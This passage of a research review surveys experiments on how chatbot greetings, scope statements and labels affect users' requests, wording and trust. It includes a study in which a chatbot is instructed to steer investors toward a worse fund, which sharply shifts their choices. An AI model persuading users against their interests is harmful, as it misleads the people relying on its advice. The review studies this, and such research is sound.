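| Higher-risk questions, such as what one's own result means | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |

The lessons reduced people's intention to ask the riskier questions but not the others, even though people who saw the animation also trusted ChatGPT less overall (2.58 out of 5, against 3.17 with no lesson). This suggests that people can learn to distinguish between kinds of question rather than just becoming warier of everything. A designer would want to see the same pattern in real requests.

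But the lesson had taught participants which questions were riskier, so they may have been repeating what they had just learned. The researchers warn that people may not act on their intentions, and might pay less attention if they were free to scroll past. The messages also came from health researchers in a survey, whereas a scope declaration comes from the assistant just as someone is about to type.

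The animation group averaged 2.39 for asking ChatGPT whether to see a doctor, compared with 3.13 for people who had seen no lesson, but nobody in the trial needed an answer either. To find out whether the message would make the assistant principal ask less often, someone would have to show it to her on a working day and record what she typed.

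## Experiments with opening prompts and guidance

Ayre and colleagues' trial measured what people intended to ask. Other researchers have changed what a system says first and recorded what people then said or typed. Many were engineers who wanted callers to use words a speech recogniser could handle, so they studied wording more often than subject matter.

A greeting can change a request's form (its wording, length and level of detail), its goal (what the person wants), or both. A student who types "CI formula?" and one who asks for help working out a 95% confidence interval from 30 measurements probably have the same goal, and an analyst would classify both requests as statistics. A question about painkillers has a different goal. A change of form can affect the quality of the answer, but only a change of goal should alter the distribution of requests.

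### Copying the program

Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, asked 48 working adults from the Baltimore area to manage a company's stock records by computer. They worked through 30 memos, including one reporting that a shelf had collapsed and only one rust-coloured ashtray was left. An experimenter read or heard their messages and entered the proper commands, while participants believed that the program understood everyday English. This is called a Wizard of Oz study. Half of the participants typed, and the others spoke into a microphone connected to a dummy device called the "COMPUVOICE III".

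The program's messages were either conversational ("What do you want to do next?"), averaging 5.1 words, or terse ("What next?"), averaging 2.9. Participants were not told to match the program, but those who saw conversational messages wrote or spoke an average of 4.9 words at a time, compared with 3.1 for those who saw terse ones.

Zoltan-Ford also varied enforcement separately from wording. For half of the participants, the computer carried out any request, however they phrased it. For the rest, it accepted only its own vocabulary and phrasing and answered anything else with an error message. About 90% of the restricted participants' first attempts matched the program's style, compared with 35% of the unrestricted participants' messages. Terse phrasing was easier to copy. Without enforcement, participants matched it exactly 51% of the time and the conversational phrasing only about 19%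 of the time.

Exact matching is a strict test, and 78% of the unrestricted messages at least contained the program's verb. Most participants said afterwards that they had used the program's words because it was easy and they were fairly sure the program would understand them. The restricted participants sent an average of 10.5 badly worded messages each while they learned. Unlike the unrestricted participants, they did not become more satisfied with computers.

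People still copy the style of the programs they talk to, even though current chatbots accept almost any phrasing. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and finds that users drift towards the model's style at about the same rate as people drift towards each other's.

### Questions and menus on the telephone

Companies that automated their telephone lines had to choose between asking callers an open question and reading them a menu. For *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems* (2003), Witt and Williams diverted live calls from two hotlines and checked whether each caller's first reply contained enough information to route the call correctly.

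The first hotline gave technical support for a consumer electronics company. Some callers heard a menu of four options: tech support, repairs, product information and store locations. Others heard "What can I help you with?", a 2.5-second pause, and then the same options. Witt and Williams also varied what came before the question.

| What callers heard first | Routable replies, menu | Routable replies, open question | Confused replies, menu | Confused replies, open question |
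|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welcome | 47% | 31% | 3% | 25% |
| A welcome and a short sound | 54% | 36% | 4% | 36% |
| A welcome, the sound, a named virtual assistant and a notice that the service had changed | 67% | 46% | 2% | 18% |

Confused replies were those like "Hello?". The menu did better each time, even though callers who got the open question could hear the same options if they waited. This suggests that people benefit from learning the scope before they have to speak. The longest introduction had the best results with both kinds of question, but the open-question figures of 36% and 46% came from only 53 and 44 callers, so that rise could be due to chance.

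Some callers answered the open question with just the name of a product, so it was unclear whether they wanted to repair it or buy one. Witt and Williams suspected that "What can I help you with?" prompts people to name a thing, and that "How can I help you?" might have worked better. Counting these replies as successes narrowed the menu's lead over the open question but did not eliminate it.

The second hotline handled personnel matters for a telecommunications company's employees, who were somewhat familiar with the service. Here the menu no longer had an advantage. It produced routable replies in 71% of calls, compared with 67% to 73% for four versions of the open question. Witt and Williams conclude that open questions work better for callers who know a service, but a lead of one or two points is too small to show that. It is safer to conclude that people who already know what a line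 is for gain little from hearing its options. Similarly, the statistics tutor's greeting might matter most to first-year students in their first week.

Designers can also keep the open question and add examples. Sheeder and Balogh, in *Say it Like You Mean it* (2003), compared examples placed before and after the opening question, some phrased as keywords and others as natural questions or statements. Natural examples placed before the question significantly improved routing. Witt and Williams also used natural examples on the personnel line, such as "I need to reset my web password". Where the examples appeared made almost no difference to the share of first replies that were routable (72% with the examples before the question, 73% after it), perhaps because the employees did not need the help.

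People can also change what they ask for when they learn that help is available. Witt and Williams cite an earlier experiment with an automated banking service, in which one style of prompt told people how to get a list of options but didn't read the list out. Sixty-nine percent of the people who heard it began by asking for "help".

### Instructions with and without enforcement

An assistant can tell people how to talk to it. In *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004) gave users of a spoken information service brief instructions to "speak simply". A hidden experimenter rejected conversational or complicated requests and accepted plain ones. All the users adapted well enough to complete their tasks, and their comments afterwards showed that they had kept the acceptable style in mind. But users received both the instructions and the rejections, so either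 could have caused the change.

Two years later the same researchers tried a gentler method with a telephone guide to films in Pittsburgh. The guide worked best with a fixed pattern of speech, such as "theater is Showcase North". In *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti* (2006), Tomko and Rosenfeld randomly assigned 29 adults without significant programming experience to the ordinary guide or to a version that also accepted many natural phrasings. When someone used a natural phrasing, this version repeated the request in the fixed pattern to encourage the user to adopt it.

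Hearing the preferred pattern did not lead users to adopt it more often. They used it in 63.8% of their requests, compared with 64.6% for people using the ordinary guide. Tomko and Rosenfeld thought that getting an answer without rephrasing had influenced users more than hearing the preferred version. In their previous work, some people had taken a tutorial, said they understood the system, and forgotten what to say as soon as they began.

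Zoltan-Ford's unrestricted participants did copy the program's style, so people don't need enforcement to adapt. But copying a short phrase that appears on a screen is easier than adopting an unfamiliar grammar heard over the telephone. The film guide also suggests that if the statistics tutor says it sticks to statistics but then answers questions about anything, students may learn more about its scope from its answers than from its greeting.

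### The robot waiter

Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, tested a spoken explanation of a machine's abilities more directly. They recruited 120 people to play restaurant guests in a kitchen laboratory in Sweden, and analysed results from 113, excluding the rest because of technical problems and an incomplete questionnaire. A humanoid robot seated the guests and took their orders, using GPT-4 to compose its replies. Each guest visited three times, acting as they would in a restaurant on the first visit and following a scenario on the other two.

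Every guest met one of three versions of the robot. When it detected a misunderstanding, the baseline robot apologised and carried on. The reactive robot explained what it had heard and what it had expected to hear. The proactive robot described its abilities in advance. In a sample greeting, it said that it would seat the guest and take an order, warned that it might misunderstand, and asked the guest to repeat anything it missed. It offered to help with "small questions" but added, "I work best, if we stick to the conversation flow".

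Guests of the proactive robot talked to it more as they would to a human waiter.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per utterance, first visit | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |
| Words per utterance, second visit | 6.04 | 6.94 | 7.72 |
| Words per utterance, third visit | 6.92 | 7.51 | 8.15 |
| One-word utterances | 10.6% | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Direct requests for food | 20% | 18% | 15% |
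| Utterances giving information | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Utterances requesting information | 13% | 13% | 16% |

One guest said only "Pizza" to the baseline robot, while a guest talking to the proactive robot explained that a friend was vegan and gluten-free and asked whether the restaurant had anything suitable. The number of utterances per visit did not differ significantly between the two versions.

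This result is surprising because asking guests to stick to the conversation flow sounds like asking for short, predictable answers. Guests may have paid more attention to the offer to help with small questions, which could explain some of the extra requests for information. They may also have relaxed once they knew what would happen if the robot misunderstood them. Reimann and colleagues favour a related explanation, that guests used longer sentences because they were confident the robot could handle them. The questionnaires provide limited support for this. Guests enjoyed the proactive robot more than the baseline one (3.93 against 3.34 out of 5) and were more willing to use it again, but their trust in its performance was not significantly higher.

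These findings about speech are exploratory. Reimann and colleagues registered the study in advance, but their hypotheses were about the questionnaire ratings, not what the guests said. GPT sorted the utterances into types, and people then corrected its work. The mix of types differed between groups by a statistically significant amount, but the test treats every utterance as independent, and each guest contributed about 19. The groups also differed in their experience with social robots. Three of the 37 guests who met the proactive robot were completely unfamiliar with social robots, compared with 11 of the 40 who met the baseline one.

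Some of the difference in length might come from the recording. In a random sample of ten interactions with each version, guests started talking before the robot was listening eight times with the baseline robot and never with the proactive one. If the robot missed the beginning of a sentence, the transcript would contain fewer words than the guest said. The difference on the first visit was only 0.7 words per utterance, so a modest number of clipped sentences could account for part of it.

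### Longer greetings and longer replies

The proactive robot's sample greeting is also longer, at 64 words compared with 16 for the baseline robot. Zoltan-Ford's participants matched the length of the program's messages, and she cites interview research in which longer questions drew longer answers. One such analysis found the same correlation in 61 of President Kennedy's news conferences. The guests might therefore have spoken for longer after any long greeting, even one about the restaurant's history.

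A study of a Swedish telephone company's customer service line suggests that length is not the whole explanation. *Potential Benefits of Human-Like Dialogue Behaviour in the Call Routing Domain* (Gustafson, Heldner and Edlund, 2008) compared two versions of the line with real customers. In both versions, the company's own operators secretly chose which recorded phrases to play. The original greeting, 48 words long in English translation, invited callers to describe their request in their own words, but many answered with a word or two, as if choosing from a menu.

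The new version began with a separate announcement that the caller was being directed to an automatic operator. After seven seconds of silence, a casual voice gave a shorter greeting than the original, "Welcome to Telia how may I help you?" Callers then described their problems at considerably greater length than with the original version, and about as fully as other callers had to a human operator. With the new version, 94% of calls succeeded, up from 89%, and the share of callers who hung up during the greeting or immediately after it fell from 9% to 3%.

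The effect cannot be attributed to the greeting alone, because the new version also let the operators play encouraging sounds such as "uh-huh" while the caller was talking. But the comparison suggests that people judge what kind of listener they have from how it talks, and adjust their speech accordingly. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds a similar adjustment in writing. People's messages to language-model assistants were shorter and more direct than their messages to human agents, which scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality.

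The robot study did not include a version of the robot that gave an equally long greeting without mentioning its abilities, so it can't separate the effect of the greeting's length from that of its content. It is better evidence that an introduction can change how people speak than that describing the robot's abilities causes the change.

### Guidance after the greeting

A designer can also hold some information back until people need it. In *Exploring Users' Preferences for Chatbot's Guidance Type and Timing*, Wu, Yeh and colleagues (2021) had people book travel and cinema tickets with a chatbot that gave guidance as either examples or rules. The guidance appeared before people chose a task, at the start of the task, after a failure, or when they pressed a help button. Another group received no guidance, which made nine conditions in total. Each participant completed 12 set tasks under one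 condition, looked at the other eight, and ranked all nine.

The first 24 of the study's 126 participants liked examples at the start of a task best, giving them an average score of 6.63 out of 9. Examples on request scored 6.25. Guidance after a failure scored 4.25 for examples and 4.00 for rules, because people resented having to fail before they got help. No guidance scored 2.54. One participant liked being able to copy an example and change the date. Guidance before people had chosen a task, which is when most scope declarations appear, scored 5.17 for examples and 5.42 for rules. Some people said they preferred to skip the introduction and start talking.

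These are preferences, and the most popular guidance might not be the most effective. They suggest that the statistics tutor could keep its greeting short and show an example when a student opens a topic. The tutor still has to state what it will not do before then, because a student who wants to ask about painkillers will not open a statistics topic and would never see the statement there.

An assistant can also guide people by asking them questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 Americans discuss a health question of their own with two chatbots, in random order. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without special instructions. The other was a "Wayfinding AI", which the researchers trained from the same model to ask for relevant details. The Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8%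 for the ordinary model.

Users of the Wayfinding AI spent many more of their turns supplying details that it had asked for, such as whether a rash was painful. Users of the ordinary model more often asked it to expand on an answer, changed the topic, or stopped early. One person asked about a vaccine and then whether type 2 diabetes was reversible. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary model. Conversations about other health questions did not differ significantly in length.

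The two chatbots also looked different. The Wayfinding AI put its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so Sayres and colleagues could not separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the questions. Their preliminary interviews suggest that layout matters. When an earlier version placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, only one of ten people answered them directly, and another took them for "rhetorical questions". In a previous round, all ten people had answered a version that asked its questions first and held back its answer.

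In another conversation from those interviews, a man first asked for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. When the chatbot asked him questions, he said that his own count was 642,000, above the normal range, and that he was taking the drug hydroxyurea. He probably had the same goal from the start, but it became clear only after the chatbot's questions.

### The goals people bring

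In most of these experiments the researchers chose the participants' goals. Zoltan-Ford's participants were given memos, and Tomko and Rosenfeld's were given a sheet of questions about films. The robot's guests worked from a scenario that gave each of them one friend who was vegan and another who could not eat gluten. On the first visit guests could say what they liked, but they had come to order a meal and had little reason to ask the robot for anything else.

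The telephone callers and the people with health questions brought their own goals. But the callers had decided to ring before they heard the greeting, and Witt and Williams report how many could be routed, not how many wanted each service. Sayres and colleagues recruited only people who already had a health question. Their participants tended to change topic more with the ordinary model, which is some evidence that an assistant's behaviour can affect which goals come up later in a conversation.

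Zoltan-Ford also found, almost by accident, that in the later part of the session, people who spoke to the computer looked up nearly twice as many stock records as people who typed, although their tasks did not require it. They were checking that the computer had understood them, which was easy to do by speaking. People may make a request more often when it takes less effort, even if their assigned task stays the same. A "check this answer" button might therefore do more to make a student cautious than a warning that the tutor sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

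The finding that best transfers to the tutor is that people readily adopt the wording and level of detail they are shown. Showing students an example such as "I got a p-value of 0.03 from this table. Is my working right?" before they type should encourage them to give their results and ask something specific. That could improve the answers they get, but it could also lead more students to word out-of-scope requests as statistics exercises, which an analyst can easily miscount.

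Suggested prompts may have more influence on goals, since each proposes both what to ask and how to ask it. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes personalised conversation starters from summaries of a user's past sessions. Its developers tested it for more than a month in a large conversational service where people could ask whatever they wanted. They aimed to help people start a conversation, not to steer them towards suitable requests. A university could run the same kind of live test on its tutor's greeting if it sorted requests by subject as well as counting how many students started a conversation.

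## Experiments that describe the same assistant in different ways

A university could reword its tutor's greeting without changing the software, and several research groups have tested this kind of change. Participants all use the same system or read the same answers, but the researchers describe the assistant differently to different people. Most of the descriptions concern the assistant's ability, motives or character, and few cover what it will refuse, so the experiments test framing more than declared scope. They provide a lot of evidence about users' expectations and ratings, some about their reliance on the assistant, and very little about what they ask.

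### A travel bot called a toddler

Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a holiday by text chat with what appeared to be a travel bot. Participants compared trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris, then chose a hotel and two flights. Five customer-service workers actually wrote the bot's replies, and the researchers had trained them to answer neutrally from a fixed database. When someone asked about anything outside the database, the workers said they didn't have that information. The workers didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant.

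The description was a single sentence naming the kind of person the bot was modelled after. The researchers chose four labels that other people had rated high or low on competence and on warmth (qualities such as good nature and sincerity).

| | Warmer | Colder |
|---|---|---|
| More competent | Trained professional travel assistant | Shrewd travel executive |
| Less competent | Toddler | Inexperienced teenager |

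A fifth group saw no label. The analysis covered 140 people, after the researchers excluded 13 who suspected that a human was replying.

| Average rating, out of 5 | Low-competence labels | High-competence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to use the bot again | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

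People who saw no label expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as in the groups whose label mentioned a professional or an executive. A flattering label therefore raised expectations of the chatbot only slightly, while a modest one lowered them a good deal.

Khadpe and colleagues take the reversal after the chat as support for contrast theory, because the bot beat the low expectations by a wider margin. They conclude that people forgive fewer mistakes in a bot that sounds competent. But the average rating also rose in the high-competence groups, from 3.10 to 3.58, so those people were pleasantly surprised too, though less than the others. Skilled humans wrote the bot's replies, which rarely disappointed anyone. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about a statistics tutor that is advertised as an expert and then gets the arithmetic wrong.

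People were, by contrast, more willing to cooperate with a bot with a warm label (4.23, against 3.85 for a cold one), but the label made no significant difference to whether they intended to use it again.

A follow-up experiment tested how modest a label has to be by comparing five warm labels of increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Intention to use the bot again averaged 4.42 for the toddler label, 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler label scored significantly higher than those three, and no other differences were significant. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from a moderately humble label. Still, most of the visible benefit came from the toddler label, which no university would use for its tutor.

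### Attracting users and keeping them

Everyone in those experiments had to use the bot, whatever its label. Khadpe and colleagues then showed the four original labels to 80 new people, who rated, without using a bot, how likely they were to try such a system and keep using it. The bots with competent-sounding labels averaged 2.95 out of 5, and the others averaged 1.5. The "toddler" label scored 1.63, although the bot had been popular with people who used it under that label, and the "trained professional" label scored 3.35.

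A provider therefore faces a conflict between attracting users and setting modest expectations. In a hypothetical example, if 600 of 1,000 students try a tutor that sounds like a professional and half of them stay, it has 300 regular users. If only 200 try one that sounds like a beginner, it has 160 regular users even if 80% stay.

The label can also change who uses the assistant, and therefore the mix of requests it receives. A trial that randomly assigns greetings after students have opened the tutor will miss this effect, because the name and advertising have already influenced which students opened it.

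Khadpe and colleagues suggest two approaches, neither of which they tested. An assistant could advertise itself as competent and then lower expectations once the conversation begins, for instance by mentioning that it is still learning to answer such questions. Or it could start as a trainee and become a full professional over time. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) proposes that voice assistants change their framing with the situation. It also acknowledges that a consistent framing gives people a stable basis for their expectations, and that an unexpected shift can disorient them.

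A scope declaration may avoid some of this conflict because it can combine a confident statement of purpose with a modest one about reliability. For example, "I help with first-year statistics, but check my arithmetic" gives a student a reason to try the tutor and a reason to be careful. A label such as "toddler" or "professional" gives only one overall impression, so Khadpe and colleagues' results can't show whether this combination works.

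### A chatbot that cares

Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, varied what people believed about a chatbot's motives. Their 310 participants each talked to a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, others that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and the rest that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service.

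About half the participants in each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s.

People accepted some descriptions more readily than others. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot cared came to believe it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the paper's lead authors, thought the negative description had prompted people to form their own opinion. A provider can probably raise people's trust in an assistant more easily than it can make them wary of it.

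The descriptions changed how people rated the GPT-3 chatbot.

| Average agreement, out of 7 | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| It is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |

The descriptions made no significant difference to the same ratings of ELIZA, which averaged about 2 or lower whatever people had heard. Users agreed strongly, at more than 6 out of 7, that ELIZA often said things that made no sense. Apparently, it failed so plainly that a good description could not improve its ratings.

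The flattering description raised people's opinion of the mental health chatbot's advice, whereas flattering labels had lowered the travel bot's ratings. The two results are compatible because the description praised the chatbot's intentions and the labels praised the travel bot's ability. Labels that made the travel bot sound warm had also made people more willing to cooperate with it. A designer might conclude that an assistant should sound kind but not clever, but sounding kind did not improve the mental health advice itself.

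### Does the description change the conversation?

Pataranutaporn explained the results to Scientific American as a feedback loop. People who think the chatbot cares write to it more warmly, the model replies in the same tone, and the conversation grows warmer. Suspicion has the opposite effect. ELIZA follows fixed rules, so it should mirror its users much less.

The evidence for the loop is stronger in the negative direction than in the positive. The researchers scored the sentiment of each message with two automatic tools. By both measures, people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative wrote more and more negatively as the conversation went on, and so did the chatbot. People who thought it cared did not become significantly more positive by either measure, though the chatbot's replies to them did by one measure. ELIZA's replies showed no significant trend in any group.

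Cause and effect are also unclear in these trends, because Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped people by what they believed after the conversation, not by what the researchers had told them before it. Someone might have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the chat became unpleasant. The random assignment supports the claim that descriptions change ratings, but it doesn't establish that they start the loop.

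### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested a video of nearly five minutes, which is much longer than a greeting, where most people will read about a sentence. Their first experiment, in November 2024, involved 470 American adults who knew little about AI. Some watched no video, and the others watched one of three that had the same narrator and the same explanation of how language models learn from text.

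The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses and gave tips, such as asking for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of typing "tell me about Paris". The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares. It also drew the model as a robot, while the other two drew it as a labelled box, so the pictures may have contributed to the companion video's effect.

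Afterwards, participants rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned. So these viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard, although they still thought it unlikely that a language model has feelings.

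Believing that a model has more of a mind did not make people trust it more. Trust in its output averaged 4.77 out of 7 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video. People who saw the tool or machine video were more confident than those who saw no video that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70). A student with that confidence might try more ambitious requests, but the experiment could not test this because participants did not use a model.

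### Reliance on the answers

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Each question had two possible answers and was about something few people would know, such as whether anyone can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves. One answer said that diving at Port Royal was possible, that the government had completely banned it, and that tour companies offered it.

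The videos again changed beliefs about mental capacities but had no significant effect on overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video.

The machine video did change how people treated contradictions. Across all the groups, agreement was 85.2% when Theta's answer was consistent and 62.3% when it contradicted itself. The drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video, from 87.3% to 57.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

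That vigilance is of limited use if the visible flaw doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer. Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, and participants overall were about equally accurate with both (44.9% and 45.1%). They also agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Contradictions may be a better warning sign in real use, but a student who has learned to distrust muddled explanations will still accept a clear one that contains an arithmetic mistake.

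Brief experience with Theta also weakened some of the videos' effects. People who watched the companion video and then worked through Theta's answers rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet used Theta.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured reliance with money at stake. Participants chose between two index funds. One was certain to leave them better off, but the fees made it hard to see which. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini advised them and was instructed to promote one of the funds. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one was 29.3 points lower than without advice.

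Greubel and colleagues described this chatbot neutrally to some people and told others that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor followed the advice. The chatbot's instructions had a large effect on people's choices, but its description made almost no difference to how persuasive it was. Many people disregarded the bank's interest as a reason for suspicion, just as many disregarded the warning that a mental health chatbot was manipulative.

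### Specialist and generalist labels

Two experiments bear on the objection that a narrow scope declaration breeds unearned trust by sounding like a qualification.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested a specialist label on 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice about lowering cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing eggs. The researchers attributed the advice to a licensed human nurse, to an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. They removed anyone who could not identify the source, so the results cover only people who had noticed the label.

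| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice on cholesterol and chest pain, out of 5 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should follow that advice, out of 4 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source, out of 7 | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The specialist label produced no overall gain in trust. The AI nurse scored slightly below ChatGPT on all three measures, but none of the differences was significant. With more than 1,000 people in the two AI groups, the study would probably have detected even a modest benefit. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense averaged 3.46 for credibility, while accurate advice that contradicted it averaged 3.12.

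Landrum and colleagues point out that familiarity may have helped ChatGPT, since nobody had used the AI nurse before. An earlier British experiment avoided this problem by leaving out brand names. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, showed 199 people arguments on health, finance and politics and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a fictional reader was to be persuaded. In the health case, the reader was deciding whether to take an invented stomach drug.

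| Average persuasiveness, out of 100 | "AI-generated" | From an AI trained on data from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The specialist AI scored higher each time, but never significantly. With roughly 50 people per label, chance could easily produce gaps of this size, and the experiment could just as easily have missed a real effect. It was not very sensitive to expertise of any kind, since even a medical doctor was not significantly more persuasive than "an average UK citizen". Landrum and colleagues' larger study is therefore better evidence against the objection.

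Landrum and colleagues did find a possible effect of the medical label in one group. People who scored high on medical scepticism, who tend to agree that they understand their health better than most doctors, rated the AI nurse as more competent than less sceptical people did. They did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis. But other research that Landrum and colleagues cite finds that sceptics are less likely to have a regular doctor and more likely to delay seeing one, so a medical label may raise trust most among the people least likely to check the advice with a professional.

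Whether the scoped greeting does harm depends on how much the specialist label increases trust. In the invented comparison of the two greetings, students act on about 27 wrong answers a month with the open greeting. With the scoped greeting, they act on about 22 if the share of answers they accept unchecked stays at 30%, and on more than 27 only if that share rises above roughly 36%. Neither study of specialist labels suggests a large general rise in trust, but both asked participants to judge advice for somebody else, and neither measured whether participants caught a mistake.

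Experiments on personas, in which a chatbot plays a character, are harder to interpret because the character usually changes how the chatbot writes. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people look up health information using a chatbot with one of two personas, which differed in warmth and formality. The persona affected how often people used the pages the chatbot cited, but this was an effect of writing style rather than of different labels on identical answers.

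Degachi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Biro, Linder and Neyens in which people found a "nursing student" chatbot less usable than a "nurse" or "doctor". Humble labels had the opposite effect on the travel bot, raising its usability ratings. People may welcome humility more in a travel agent than in someone advising them about their health, or the chatbots' different language may explain the result.

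### What people asked for

None of these experiments sorted requests by subject or counted how many were out of scope. In some of them, people could not make requests.

| Study | Could people write their own messages? | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues, chat experiments | Yes, within a set travel task | Expectations, ratings, and the wording and length of chats |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Yes, with a mental health chatbot | Beliefs, ratings, and the tone and length of chats |
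| Chen and colleagues | Only an optional follow-up question, in the second experiment | Beliefs and reliance |
| Greubel and colleagues | Yes, about one investment choice | Reliance |
| Landrum and colleagues | No | Ratings of advice and its source |
| Teigen and colleagues | No | Ratings of persuasiveness |

The travel chats provide the most suggestive evidence. Khadpe and colleagues sorted every word into categories such as positive emotion and self-reference, and found no significant differences between the labels. Counting words this way is a crude way to detect differences in what people asked, because a question about breakfast and a question about visas could use much the same categories of words. The researchers also note that the task gave people no reason to go off topic.

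People wrote more to the bots with warm labels, an average of 101 words per conversation against 82, and chatted for about four minutes longer. The researchers read the conversations and had the impression that these people asked more questions and explored more of what the bot could do, for example by asking about checked luggage and hotel amenities. Some of the questions went beyond the database, and the bot could only apologize. A warm label might therefore increase out-of-scope requests even if the stated purpose stays the same, but this is a hypothesis because nobody counted those questions.

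In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, people could write a follow-up question for Theta. They did so after 43% of its self-contradictory answers and 22% of its consistent ones. The researchers did not compare this rate across the videos describing Theta, so the result shows that self-contradictory answers prompt more follow-ups, but not whether the description affects how often people ask questions.

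The history of two Microsoft chatbots suggests that describing an assistant differently may have larger effects outside the laboratory. Khadpe and colleagues note that Xiaoice and Tay used the same underlying technology. Microsoft marketed Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear", and it gained millions of users. The company described Tay as an "AI that's got no chill", and withdrew it after it attracted abuse from internet trolls. Tay's description may have attracted people who wanted to misbehave, but the two chatbots also had different audiences, so the descriptions can't fully explain the different outcomes.

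The conversations in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study would be a better place to look for an effect on requests. The descriptions did not change how long people talked to the GPT-3 chatbot, but the topics varied. Some people raised their own mental health problems, either to test the chatbot or because they wanted to discuss them, and others asked it directly about its abilities. The researchers did not report whether people who had been told that the chatbot cared were more likely to confide in it. Sorting the transcripts by the description each person received would show whether a single sentence can change what people are willing to discuss with a chatbot.

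## Trials that measured requests after people were told the limits

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues told university students what an AI tutor would and would not do, then categorized each student's first message. This is the closest published test of the statistics tutor's two greetings. Ayre and colleagues ran the next closest trial. They taught people which health questions suit ChatGPT, but recorded what people intended to ask instead of what they typed.

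### A tutor that showed its instructions

Bo and colleagues studied students in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. For bonus marks, the students answered four questions about locking, the rules that stop two users from changing the same database record at once. Of 219 enrolled students, 199 completed the assignment, and 188 of those chatted with the tutor, which ran on GPT-4.

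Each student answered the first question alone, then could use the tutor and revise the answer. Before chatting, the student had to spend at least 20 seconds on one of three randomly assigned pages. One showed the tutor's full system prompt, the normally hidden instructions that told GPT-4 how to guide students, described the class and the assignment, and restricted the topics it could discuss. Another summarised the prompt as goals ("hints, clarifications, and good learning strategies") and restrictions (no code snippets, direct solutions or off-topic conversation). The third showed filler text about an unrelated educational idea.

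All three groups used the same tutor with the same restrictions, and students wrote their first messages before seeing any of its replies, so any difference in those messages should come from the page.

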